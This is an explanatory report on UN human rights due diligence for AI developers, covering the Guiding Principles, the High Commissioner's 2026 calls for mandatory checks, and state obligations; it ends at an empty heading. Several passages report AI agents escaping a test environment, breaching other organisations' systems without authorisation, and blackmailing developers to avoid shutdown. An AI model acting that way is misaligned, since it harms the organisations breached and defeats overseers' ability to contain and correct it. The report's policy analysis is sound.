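# Mandatory human rights due diligence in AI development and what the UN framework asks of states that host AI companies

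## What human rights due diligence is and where the idea comes from

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company finds out how its business harms or could harm human rights, acts to prevent or reduce that harm, and accounts for what it has done. A government can do the same for the systems it buys and runs. The standard description comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which sets out 31 principles for states and companies but is not a treaty. In 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on states to make the process a legal duty for AI companies.

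### Why human rights treaties bind states and not companies

Human rights law mostly applies to governments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 listed a set of rights, and two treaties of 1966 made them legal obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as privacy, free expression and fair trial, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as work, health and education. Seven more core treaties cover subjects such as racial discrimination, torture and the rights of children. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), every state had by then ratified at least one of the nine treaties, and 80 per cent had ratified four or more.

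A state that ratifies a human rights treaty has to respect the rights in it by not interfering with them itself. It also has to protect them against others, including companies, and fulfil them by taking steps so that people can enjoy them in practice.

Companies cannot ratify these treaties, and the treaties generally place no direct obligations on them, though some other branches of international law do, such as the law of armed conflict. If a company's software rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, the applicants cannot hold the company to the Covenant. They depend on a national law against discrimination, and if the state has no such law or never enforces it, the state may be in breach of the treaty. UN documents refer to a state's "duty" and "violations", but to a company's "responsibility" and "abuses".

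### The Guiding Principles and their legal status

That arrangement left a long argument about what companies themselves owed. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked the Secretary-General to appoint someone to clarify the matter, and the job went to John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard. Ruggie held 47 consultations and expert meetings over six years, with governments, companies, civil society and communities that business had harmed. He presented a framework in 2008 and the Guiding Principles, which put it into operation, in 2011. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on the subject, endorsed them on 16 June of that year. They have three parts, usually known as pillars:

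- The state's duty to protect (Principles 1 to 10). States must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies within their territory or jurisdiction. This is a standard of conduct, so a state does not answer for every abuse that a private company commits, but it may be in breach if it fails to take such steps.
- The company's responsibility to respect (Principles 11 to 24). Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm in which they are involved. The responsibility covers companies of every size and sector, and it holds even where the local government neglects its own duty. Good works elsewhere do not offset a failure.
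- Access to remedy (Principles 25 to 31). States must take appropriate steps to ensure that people whom companies harm within their territory or jurisdiction can obtain an effective remedy, through courts or by other means. Companies should set up or join complaint procedures of their own.

The distinction between "must" and "should" matters when drafting from the UN Guiding Principles. "Must" appears in only two of the 31 principles, 1 and 25, and both restate duties that states already have under human rights law. Companies "should" respect human rights and carry out due diligence. Under a general clause at the start, nothing in the text should be read as creating new obligations in international law.

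The United Nations says the Principles are not voluntary, but its reasons are stronger for states than for companies. The duty to protect binds most states through treaties they have ratified. A company's responsibility is legally binding only where a national law or a contract makes it so. Beyond the law, the United Nations points to the "court of public opinion", meaning pressure from employees, customers, investors and others who can punish a company for bad conduct.

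The Principles do not prevent states from going further. The commentary to Principle 3 recommends "a smart mix of measures", both mandatory and voluntary. Due diligence becomes mandatory when a state orders companies to carry it out and backs the order with supervision, penalties or liability.

### The process step by step

Principle 17 has four core steps. A developer about to sell a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, would assess the tool's impact on people, act on the findings, track the results and communicate them. A policy comes before these steps and remediation after.

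1. Policy (Principle 16). The company's most senior level approves a public statement of what it expects from staff, suppliers and other partners on human rights. It then has to carry the statement into ordinary procedures, including pay incentives, purchasing and lobbying. If the developer's sales staff earn bonuses on signed contracts alone, they have a reason to ignore it.
2. Assessing impacts (Principle 18). The company works out who could suffer, which rights are at stake and how the harm would come about. The United Nations commentary asks for "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". A finding that the ranking tool "may be biased" falls well short of this. A finding that it marks down gaps in a work history, and so puts women who took time out for children at a disadvantage, is much nearer. The company should start from the whole list of recognised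 rights and consult the people at risk, or credible independent experts where it cannot reach them. It should repeat the exercise before a launch or a major change and at intervals afterwards, which for software that changes every few months means often.
3. Acting on the findings (Principle 19). Someone at the right level takes responsibility, with a budget and a place in decision-making. For the ranking tool, that person needs the power to hold up the launch.
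4. Tracking (Principle 20). The company checks whether its response worked, using numbers as well as the accounts of people affected. Complaints are one source of evidence.
5. Communicating (Principle 21). Outsiders should get enough information to judge whether the response was adequate, and a company with risks of severe harm should report formally. Disclosure should not endanger anyone or override "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality". AI developers can be expected to rely on that exception for training data and test results.
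6. Remediation (Principle 22). A company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A rejected applicant might get a fresh decision, compensation or an apology.

According to the commentary to Principle 17, due diligence should help a company answer legal claims, but companies should not assume that it will "automatically and fully absolve them from liability".

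Human rights due diligence resembles several exercises that companies already carry out. In a financial audit, an accountant checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, chiefly for investors and creditors. In a data protection impact assessment, a company examines the risks of a particular use of personal data, so forced labour at a supplier falls outside it. In a safety evaluation, testers measure what a model can do and how it behaves under set conditions. The results are useful evidence but do not identify the people whom a real use would hurt. A company may build human rights due diligence into its existing risk management, provided that it considers risks to people as well as to itself.

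### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved in it.

A company causes a harm when the harm results from its own conduct. If an AI company ranks its own job applicants with a model that screens out disabled people who could do the work, it causes discrimination, and it should stop.

Contributing means adding to a harm that another party commits. For example, a developer might give a data-labelling contractor a deadline that the contractor can meet only by making its staff work unpaid overtime. The United Nations gives a similar example of a purchasing order that a supplier cannot fill without breaking labour standards. The developer should change the deadline and use whatever influence it has over the contractor to reduce any remaining harm.

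A harm may also be directly linked to a company's operations, products or services through a business relationship, even though the company did nothing to bring it about. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* notes that mining cobalt, a metal used in digital hardware, can involve child labour. If the backup batteries in a developer's data centre contain cobalt mined by children, the developer is directly linked to that harm. It should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it does not have to provide the remedy itself, though it may take part in one.

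Many readers misunderstand the word "directly", because the link can run through several tiers of suppliers and the company need not have helped cause the harm.

The duty to provide remedy covers companies that cause or contribute to a harm but not those merely linked to it, so companies and claimants both have reason to dispute where contribution ends. The Principles contain no formula for deciding this. An employer who uses the ranking tool to reject people unfairly causes the harm. Whether the tool's developer contributed to the harm or is only linked to it will depend on facts such as what the developer knew about the flaw and what it told the buyer. One company can also hold several positions at once. BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, classes OpenAI as a supplier, a developer of foundation models (general models that others build on) and a deployer (an organisation that uses AI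 systems).

### Severity and leverage

Few companies can deal with every harm at once, so under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to repair if they waited. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far they can be restored to their previous position. A face recognition system that leads to a few wrongful imprisonments may therefore rank above a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong opening hours.

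Ordinary risk management weighs the size of a loss against its probability. Human rights due diligence puts severity first and uses probability mainly to decide the order of work in some cases. A grave harm remains a concern even if it is unlikely. Under the United Nations commentary, severity is relative to the other harms the same company has found. This works well enough for setting priorities within one company, but a statute that attaches duties to "severe" harm would need its own threshold.

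Leverage is a company's ability to change another party's wrongful conduct. It affects what the company can reasonably do, but not whether it has a responsibility. A small developer with no leverage over a large cloud provider still has to respond to abuse in the provider's operations if its own product depends on those operations.

A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it can try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. The commentary makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. A developer that can get suitable chips from only one manufacturer could argue that it is in this position. Even so, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the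 company should see change before deciding whether to leave. For as long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the problem and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

### Two meanings of "due diligence", and home and host states

Lawyers also use "due diligence" to mean a standard for judging states. A state meets it by taking reasonable steps against harm that it could foresee, including harm by private companies, even if the harm still happens. The International Court of Justice applied the standard to environmental harm in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. A University of Auckland commentary quotes the Court as saying that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm so far as possible. The two meanings are connected when a state meets its own standard by placing duties on companies. Subedi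 (2025), in *Interlinkages between Human Rights, Climate Action and Due Diligence Obligations of States*, expects states to respond to the climate opinion in that way.

A June 2026 study by the High Commissioner's office, OHCHR, applies the phrase "human rights due diligence" to governments, so readers who see it in a UN document on AI have to check who is supposed to carry it out. *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, reports that the office recommends that states use the process to find and prevent harm from AI, above all in public services and military use, and that they regulate the companies that develop and deploy AI.

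In business and human rights writing, a company's home state is the country where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, and a host state is a foreign country where it operates. For a Californian developer that hires data labellers in Kenya, the United States is the home state and Kenya is a host state. Türk speaks of "States hosting" frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but these states are usually called home states.

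### The UN bodies and the force of what they produce

Four kinds of UN body account for most of the documents on this subject.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it produces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects | Resolutions, including the one endorsing the Guiding Principles | Political; creates no treaty obligations |
| High Commissioner and OHCHR | A senior UN official and staff | Studies, guidance, public statements | Recommendation |
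| Working Group on Business and Human Rights | Five independent experts, whom the Council appoints | Annual reports, country visits, letters to governments and companies | Recommendation |
| Treaty committees | Independent experts, usually one committee for each core treaty | General comments on a treaty's meaning, reviews of states' records, views on individual complaints | The treaty binds states that have ratified it; the committee's reading carries weight but, on the usual view, does not bind by itself |

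The UN Human Rights Council's language reflects the limits of its power. In its 2023 resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which states adopted without a vote, the Council "requests" reports from OHCHR, whose work it can direct, but only encourages states and technology companies to put the Guiding Principles into practice.

OHCHR and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights have done most of the work of applying the Principles to AI. OHCHR's B-Tech programme on technology companies has classified the human rights risks of generative AI. The Working Group's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) deals with governments and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. The Working Group largely left development aside, but noted that the duty to protect and the responsibility to respect apply at every stage of a system's life.

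The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from both the UN and the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty specifically on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It applies to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objects that each signatory may decide how far the convention's measures apply to all other private companies, "if at all".

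## What the High Commissioner has asked for

Volker Türk's request for a legal duty on AI companies developed between a speech to a business forum in November 2025 and an open letter in September 2026. He began with general warnings and calls for impact assessments, and by the end was asking the governments that could pass such a law to make due diligence compulsory.

### From a moratorium to mandatory due diligence

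In September 2021, Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, to last until adequate safeguards existed. She also called for a ban on AI applications that could not comply with human rights law. A moratorium on sale and use applies to finished products, so it would stop a police force from buying a face recognition system but put no duty on a company still training one. Due diligence begins at the design stage and does not by itself take anything off the market.

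Türk was pressing for regulation of business in general before he turned to AI companies. According to a 2025 document from the UN Human Rights Council's 59th session, he called voluntary measures insufficient and counted the European Union's 2024 directive on corporate sustainability due diligence as progress. When he opened the annual UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva on 24 November 2025, he warned that without proper checks people could easily misuse generative AI, and told governments and businesses to do more (UN News, *UN rights chief*, 2025).

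The High Commissioner's requests became more specific in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In an interview with UN News (2026), he asked for human rights impact assessments during the design, development and deployment of AI, and said technology companies must follow the Guiding Principles. He named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from the rapid spread of AI. An impact assessment is only one part of due diligence, and a company can complete one without ever checking whether its remedies worked.

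Türk asked for a legal duty at a conference of national human rights institutions, the independent bodies that states set up to promote and monitor rights at home. GANHRI (2026), their global alliance, dates the conference to 1 April. He wanted the institutions to document the effects of digital technologies and to use that evidence under existing laws and in drafting new ones. Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference* reports that he also asked them to press for mandatory due diligence, from the design of an AI system to its deployment. National institutions cannot pass laws themselves, but many advise governments and parliaments.

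Türk spoke at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva, on 7 July, less than three weeks after OHCHR published its study of states' own obligations. He called due diligence and impact assessments "essential", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. He compared AI with medicines, which go through 10 to 15 years of trials, regulatory review and market authorisation before they can be sold. He also denied that there is a trade-off between regulation and innovation, arguing that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards.

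The comparison with medicines supports a stricter system than the one he requested. A drug company needs a regulator's permission before it sells a drug, whereas companies carry out due diligence themselves, and a law can require it without giving any authority the power to refuse a launch. The length of drug trials is also hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no trade-off, because a wait of 10 to 15 years is a drawback even when it is justified.

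In the same speech, Türk was more exact about human oversight, which he said requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system. A legislator could use that wording almost unchanged.

### The incidents and warnings of summer 2026

Two disclosures in July made the subject more urgent. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped an offline test environment and breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the technology site Gizmodo, Anthropic said its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Fifteen US state attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face breach with demands to preserve evidence.

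On 28 July, employees of frontier developers added to the pressure by publishing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government for ways to slow the automated development of AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Türk took up the theme on 7 September, in his opening address to the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council. He said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and called for what Raja (2026), in *UN*, quotes as "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety and security. In the recording of the address, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, set out three minimum steps:

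- Countries that host AI and countries in its supply chains should agree on red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross.
- Somebody independent should verify what the industry does.
- Companies should work together much more closely on security.

He named no company, but said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He did not mention due diligence in this part of the address.

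The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out how far this departs from existing law. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, whereas Türk was describing a limit on what a system may be able to do. Campaigners had already asked for binding limits in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025. It called for governments to agree on the limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. A year later, no such agreement existed.

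The following day Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should keep developing AI but take the time to build safeguards against agents that go out of control. Amodei proposed third-party evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments.

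### The open letter of 14 September 2026

Türk had told the Council that he would write to AI companies. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he sent the letter to companies and states and shared it with the media. According to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News account carried by Global Issues, he welcomed the essay and self-regulation in general but called voluntary measures "nowhere near sufficient". He said the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security were under threat.

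The High Commissioner objects to self-regulation partly because he thinks no company should decide by itself which risks everyone else must accept. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, quotes him as writing that the world is "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies". His objection would hold even if every developer were careful, so better safety work by the companies would not answer it.

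Türk addressed most of his specific requests to home states. He wanted them to make companies report serious incidents. Any such law must define what triggers a report, and that definition largely determines which incidents a regulator hears about. If the trigger is harm to people, companies might not have to report a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the known victim was another company. If the trigger is loss of control over a model, they would have to report the breach, but not a ranking tool that had rejected disabled applicants for a year. The letter raises both existential risk and existing harm, and a law that takes both seriously needs both triggers.

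In the UN News account, home states themselves should also verify what AI systems can do. A week earlier, Türk had asked for "independent verification" without saying who would carry it out. Verification by a state may not be independent if, for example, its government buys the developer's models for its own armed forces.

The same list includes the request for mandatory due diligence. Read with the April speech, the request would cover design and development as well as deployment. The agents in the Hugging Face case escaped from a test environment, so a law that applied only once a product reached the market could have missed the incident.

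It is debatable whether due diligence suits the danger that Türk stressed most. Companies following the Guiding Principles look for specific impacts on specific people, and they cannot consult the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened and might reach everyone. But human extinction would rank first on any test of severity, however unlikely it is, so due diligence could require a developer to address the risk, though not show how to measure it. The people who verify capabilities would have to do that, so a state that adopted only due diligence or only verification would leave a gap.

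States must also hold companies accountable. Türk wrote that the few countries where the leading frontier developers are based bear "a particular obligation": they should insist that these companies behave responsibly, and act against any that fall short. Accountability could mean fines, criminal charges against managers, or civil claims by people who suffer harm. Fines go to the treasury, so they don't compensate the people harmed.

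Türk also asked China and the United States, whose companies he described as "at the forefront", to bring their rules into line with each other, because rivalry between them could otherwise set off a "race to the bottom". The same concern arises in tax and labour law, where a government that imposes costs on its own companies may fear that they will fall behind foreign rivals or move abroad. That fear gives each government an excuse to wait for the other. In the passages that UN News quotes, Türk did not make one state's obligation depend on what another state does.

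He also called on all states and companies to act "urgently through multilateral fora", such as the UN, on a plan for governing frontier models under human rights law. This is the only request that gives a role to companies, and to states without a frontier developer. In July Türk had argued that every country has a place in the AI value chain, whether it supplies data, minerals, labour or customers, and should therefore have a say.

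On 19 November, the High Commissioner told the RightsX summit in Geneva that there were still "no common rules to pace or steer AI development" (Kitson, 2026, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, via AFP). He said five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He called regulation "a no-brainer", since even a bottle of milk goes through layers of testing and rules before it reaches a shop.

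Türk also suggested training models on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That might improve how a model behaves, but the company would still need to carry out due diligence, for example to check whether its data labellers work unpaid overtime.

### How companies and campaigners responded

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly agreed with Amodei. His proposal overlaps with Türk's on outside evaluation and cooperation between governments, but his essay, as UN News summarises it, does not include a legal duty of human rights due diligence. A company can support pacing while opposing such a duty, so support for the essay is weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a bill that imposed one.

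Civil society and research groups were also writing letters. In November, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four letters, including one that the Global Network Initiative had helped to organise. Jason Pielemeier directs the Initiative, a body of technology companies, campaign groups, academics and investors.

| Letter | Date | Organisers | Signatories | Main concern |
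|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers, with two nonprofits | 1,386 by November | Asks the US government to help buy time for safety and oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 | Conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | Researchers at two US think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 | Principles for independent evaluation, comparable across countries |
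| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | MAP-AI, a project of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi | 84 | Inclusive, rights-based oversight by everyone involved |

All four treat independent oversight as essential and respond in some way to how fast AI is advancing. *Centering Human Rights* is the closest to Türk's position. Its signatories are mostly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from outside Europe and North America. They connect the race between companies and countries with widening inequality and regulators who lack the capacity to keep up. They also argue that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and engineers develop the method together. This bears on whether a mandatory due diligence law should let companies write their own assessment methods.

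Few people signed more than one of the letters, which Pielemeier takes as a sign of poor coordination across the field. The small overlap also means that a government looking for reasons to act on Türk's letter will find broad support for outside checks on AI companies. Support for human rights due diligence in particular is harder to establish, because two of the letters are mainly about how evaluators should work and another about slowing AI development.

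The United States government's response matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based there and no law of the kind Türk wants would reach most frontier developers at home without its support. His September address to the Council, shortly before he started a second term as High Commissioner, may not have helped his case there. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that he also used the address to demand accountability for deaths in US immigration custody.

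### What authority the letter has

The letter is not legally binding. The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in 1993 to promote and protect human rights, but without the power to legislate, fine companies or order governments to act.

Any legal force has to come from outside the letter, and the phrase "particular obligation" is ambiguous. Türk may have meant the duty to protect that states already have under human rights treaties, in which case a government that ignores him risks breaching a treaty. Or he may have meant that states with more influence over a danger owe the world more. That is a moral and political claim, and a government that ignores it risks criticism. A legislator who wants to cite the letter in the preamble to a bill would do better to cite the treaties as the source of the duty and the letter as a recommendation.

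OHCHR can still give practical help to a government that wants to act. Türk told the Global Dialogue in July that his office's Human Rights Advisory Service helps states govern AI in line with human rights. The UN set up the service under the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among its members.

### What a legislator would still have to decide

Neither UN News nor AFP reports a definition of "frontier", a threshold for a serious incident or a penalty for failing to carry out due diligence. Anyone turning the letter into a bill would have to supply these, and would face several larger choices on which Türk's public statements give only partial guidance:

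- Which companies the duty covers. The letter is about frontier developers, while the April speech was about AI systems in general. A small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would be outside a law based on the letter and inside one based on the speech.
- How far along the value chain a company must look. Türk has spoken of minerals, labour and data, but a duty to examine one's own models is much narrower than a duty to examine every mine and data-labelling contractor behind them.
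- What follows from a bad finding. Under the Guiding Principles a company should act on what it learns. A statute has to say whether a regulator may delay or forbid a release if the company does not, and Türk's comparisons with medicines suggest that he would favour such a power.
- How the duty relates to red lines. A red line forbids something outright, whereas due diligence leaves room to weigh measures against each other. If a state adopts both, it should make clear that a company cannot justify crossing a red line by showing that it assessed the risk carefully.
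- What an injured person can claim. Reporting, verification and due diligence are all duties that a company could owe to the state alone, and a law that stopped there would give a rejected job applicant no right to compensation or a fresh decision.

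## What a state owes when AI companies are based on its territory

Since Türk's open letter is not binding, a government that wants to know whether it must regulate its AI companies has to look at state due diligence, the standard of reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. No treaty sets the standard out as a checklist, but four questions cover most of what courts and UN committees ask:

1. Was the harm foreseeable?
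2. Did the state have jurisdiction over the people at risk, or control over the company?
3. Could the state reasonably have acted?
4. Did it act?

A state is probably in breach if it had the necessary jurisdiction or control, could have foreseen the harm, could reasonably have acted against it, and did too little.

### How the four questions apply to AI

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states both to respect the rights in it and to "ensure" them. In 2004 the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, explained in General Comment 31 that ensuring a right includes protecting people from "acts committed by private persons or entities" (quoted in International Commission of Jurists, 2015). The Committee limited this duty to rights that can apply between private parties. Privacy is one such right, because a chatbot company may misuse what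 its users tell it, whereas the right to vote mostly concerns the government.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, sets out the standard more fully. States must take "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them" against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. The Committee also expects states to continuously supervise private bodies that can cause deaths, such as hospitals, transport companies and security firms.

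A 2019 decision by the Committee on a complaint against Paraguay shows how these questions apply. Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a farmer, died after large farms near his home sprayed pesticides heavily. The danger was well documented, the farms were on Paraguayan territory, and Paraguay could have enforced its environmental rules but did not. The Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life, even though private farms did the spraying.

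It is becoming easier to show that a state could have foreseen an AI risk. After OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment, the United States could hardly call another escape unforeseeable. A claimant would still need evidence that the United States could foresee an escape threatening someone's life, although under General Comment 36 a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

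A state has control over a company with its headquarters and staff on its territory because it can inspect, fine or close the company. More than one state may have this control. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and an American parent, so both governments can regulate it. According to the UN commentary to Principle 4, if a state controls a company so closely that the company's acts count as the state's own, an abuse by the company may be a violation by the state itself. Under the same principle, states should take additional steps with companies that they own or substantially support, including requiring human rights due diligence where appropriate.

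What a state can reasonably do depends on its means. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, that a state's duty to prevent genocide varies with its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. The Court confined its ruling to genocide, but its reasoning is the best legal explanation of Türk's "particular obligation". Every state has the same duty to protect, but a state that can send inspectors into a frontier developer's offices can reasonably do more than one that can only block the developer's website.

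The last question is about what a state does, not the results it achieves. States also have discretion over their methods, which weakens the case for any one measure. A government could argue that product safety law, civil liability or licensing protects people as well as mandatory due diligence would.

### OHCHR's study of June 2026

The UN Human Rights Council requested a study of these duties in resolution 59/11, which it adopted without a vote on 7 July 2025. The study, A/HRC/62/33, came out on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled the study's presentation for 26 June. Its title covers the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies across the life cycle of new digital technologies.

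OHCHR mainly argues that states need no new legal category for AI. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca describes the study as applying a standard that is most fully developed in environmental law and that lawyers have since extended to cyberspace. It relies on three authorities in particular.

The oldest precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. A privately owned smelter in British Columbia had released fumes that damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. The United States was therefore the first major beneficiary of a rule that holds a home state responsible for failing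 to control a private company.

In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court concluded from the evidence that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

OHCHR relies most heavily on the advisory opinion on the climate emergency that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted in May 2025. According to García Salamanca, the study treats the opinion as the most advanced judicial account of due diligence. The Court required "enhanced due diligence", which includes a comprehensive assessment of future risks based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy. OHCHR applies this standard directly to AI, which is the boldest step in its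 argument because the opinion is advisory and comes from a regional court whose jurisdiction neither the United States nor China accepts.

#### Why AI strains the standard

OHCHR identifies four features of AI that make due diligence harder:

- Opacity. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given result. The problem grows when several AI agents act on each other's output, since no single agent's records may account for the harm.
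- Scale. A small rate of error reaches many people quickly. A system that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of benefit claims will harm 10,000 people for every million claims it decides.
- Dependence on data. Developers collect personal data on a large scale, and their models may act on correlations that have no causal basis. A postcode, for instance, may predict loan defaults without causing any.
- Fragmented value chains. Chip makers, cloud providers, data brokers, labelling contractors and deployers may all be in different countries, so no state oversees the whole system. García Salamanca gives exploitative labour in data labelling as a foreseeable risk that escapes regulation in this way.

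According to OHCHR, these difficulties do not lower what the law expects of a government. Due diligence requires states to act on what they "know or ought to know". Researchers have already documented biased algorithms, discriminatory outcomes and errors in automated decisions, so a government cannot excuse inaction by saying it has not read the research.

This argument works better for familiar harms than for new ones. Many studies have found discrimination in hiring software, so a state ought to know about it. But when a dangerous ability first appears in a model still under development, the developer may be the only one who knows. If a state has no way to learn what its developers discover, its ignorance may itself be a failure of due diligence. Incident reporting and state verification, both of which Türk requested, would help a government meet this part of the standard.

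#### The four functions of the state

The first of the four functions in OHCHR's guidance is prevention. States should carry out or require human rights impact assessments throughout a system's life, with special safeguards in areas such as welfare, policing, migration and military use. These assessments should cover group and cumulative harm as well as individual cases. An applicant rejected for one job because of a biased ranking tool may have a weak claim, but thousands of similar rejections can keep a whole community out of work.

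States should also regulate companies, using the "smart mix" that the Guiding Principles recommend. CADE reports that this duty covers regulating developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, and that in higher-risk contexts authorities should be able to investigate, enforce the rules and demand independent audits. OHCHR wants due diligence requirements for companies all along the supply chain, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. It cites the EU's corporate sustainability directive and AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act as models. García Salamanca calls these models emerging and heterogeneous.

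States also have a role in providing accountability and remedy. OHCHR found that existing complaint procedures for AI often produce non-binding results and that companies cite trade secrets to withhold evidence from claimants. It recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use, a right to contest decisions made with AI, and human review.

The remaining function combines public participation with international cooperation, which is meant to prevent companies from moving to a country with weaker rules. OHCHR presents participation as an obligation under Article 25 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers the right to take part in public affairs. China has not ratified the Covenant, so this is a weak basis for a demand on China.

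#### Precaution and prohibition

The precautionary principle allows or requires a government to act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. OHCHR applies it to AI used in policing, border control, migration, welfare and the military. If a state cannot adequately assess or reduce a system's risks in one of these areas, due diligence may require the state not to deploy the system, or to prohibit that use.

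In most of those areas, the state itself is the user, and a police force can comply by not buying the product. Stopping a private developer from training a model is a bigger step. It needs a legal basis and must consider other people's rights, including free expression, and the benefits that users might lose. A legislator who wants to ban dangerous capabilities can cite the study to support precaution in general, but not as authority for that particular ban.

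García Salamanca goes further and argues that precaution, combined with the "ought to know" standard, effectively makes states prove that deployment is safe. An international court might not accept this. In Corfu Channel, which OHCHR cites as authority, the International Court of Justice said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But the Court allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct proof would have been found. Claimants against a home state could ask for the same latitude when they cannot obtain a developer's test results.

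García Salamanca also criticises the study for leaving open how anyone would enforce these duties against a government that lacks the will or the technical capacity. OHCHR's last recommendation is that states use its advisory services.

#### The Council's response

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights. Yuval Shany, a law professor, summarises it in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026), published by the Institute for Ethics in AI. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the text. The Council affirmed that international law applies to AI from design onwards and called on states to take appropriate measures against harm to human rights. The preamble endorses due diligence by states and businesses. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. One of its qualifications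 is that rules on AI should reflect different national contexts and capacities, which a reluctant government can cite in its defence.

The Council's adoption of the resolution without a vote does not prove that the two leading home states agree. The United States announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Council. In 2023, China and India dissociated themselves from an earlier resolution that covered AI, though they did not demand a vote. The Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reports that China's representative objected to "controversial content".

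### How far the International Court's climate opinion carries over

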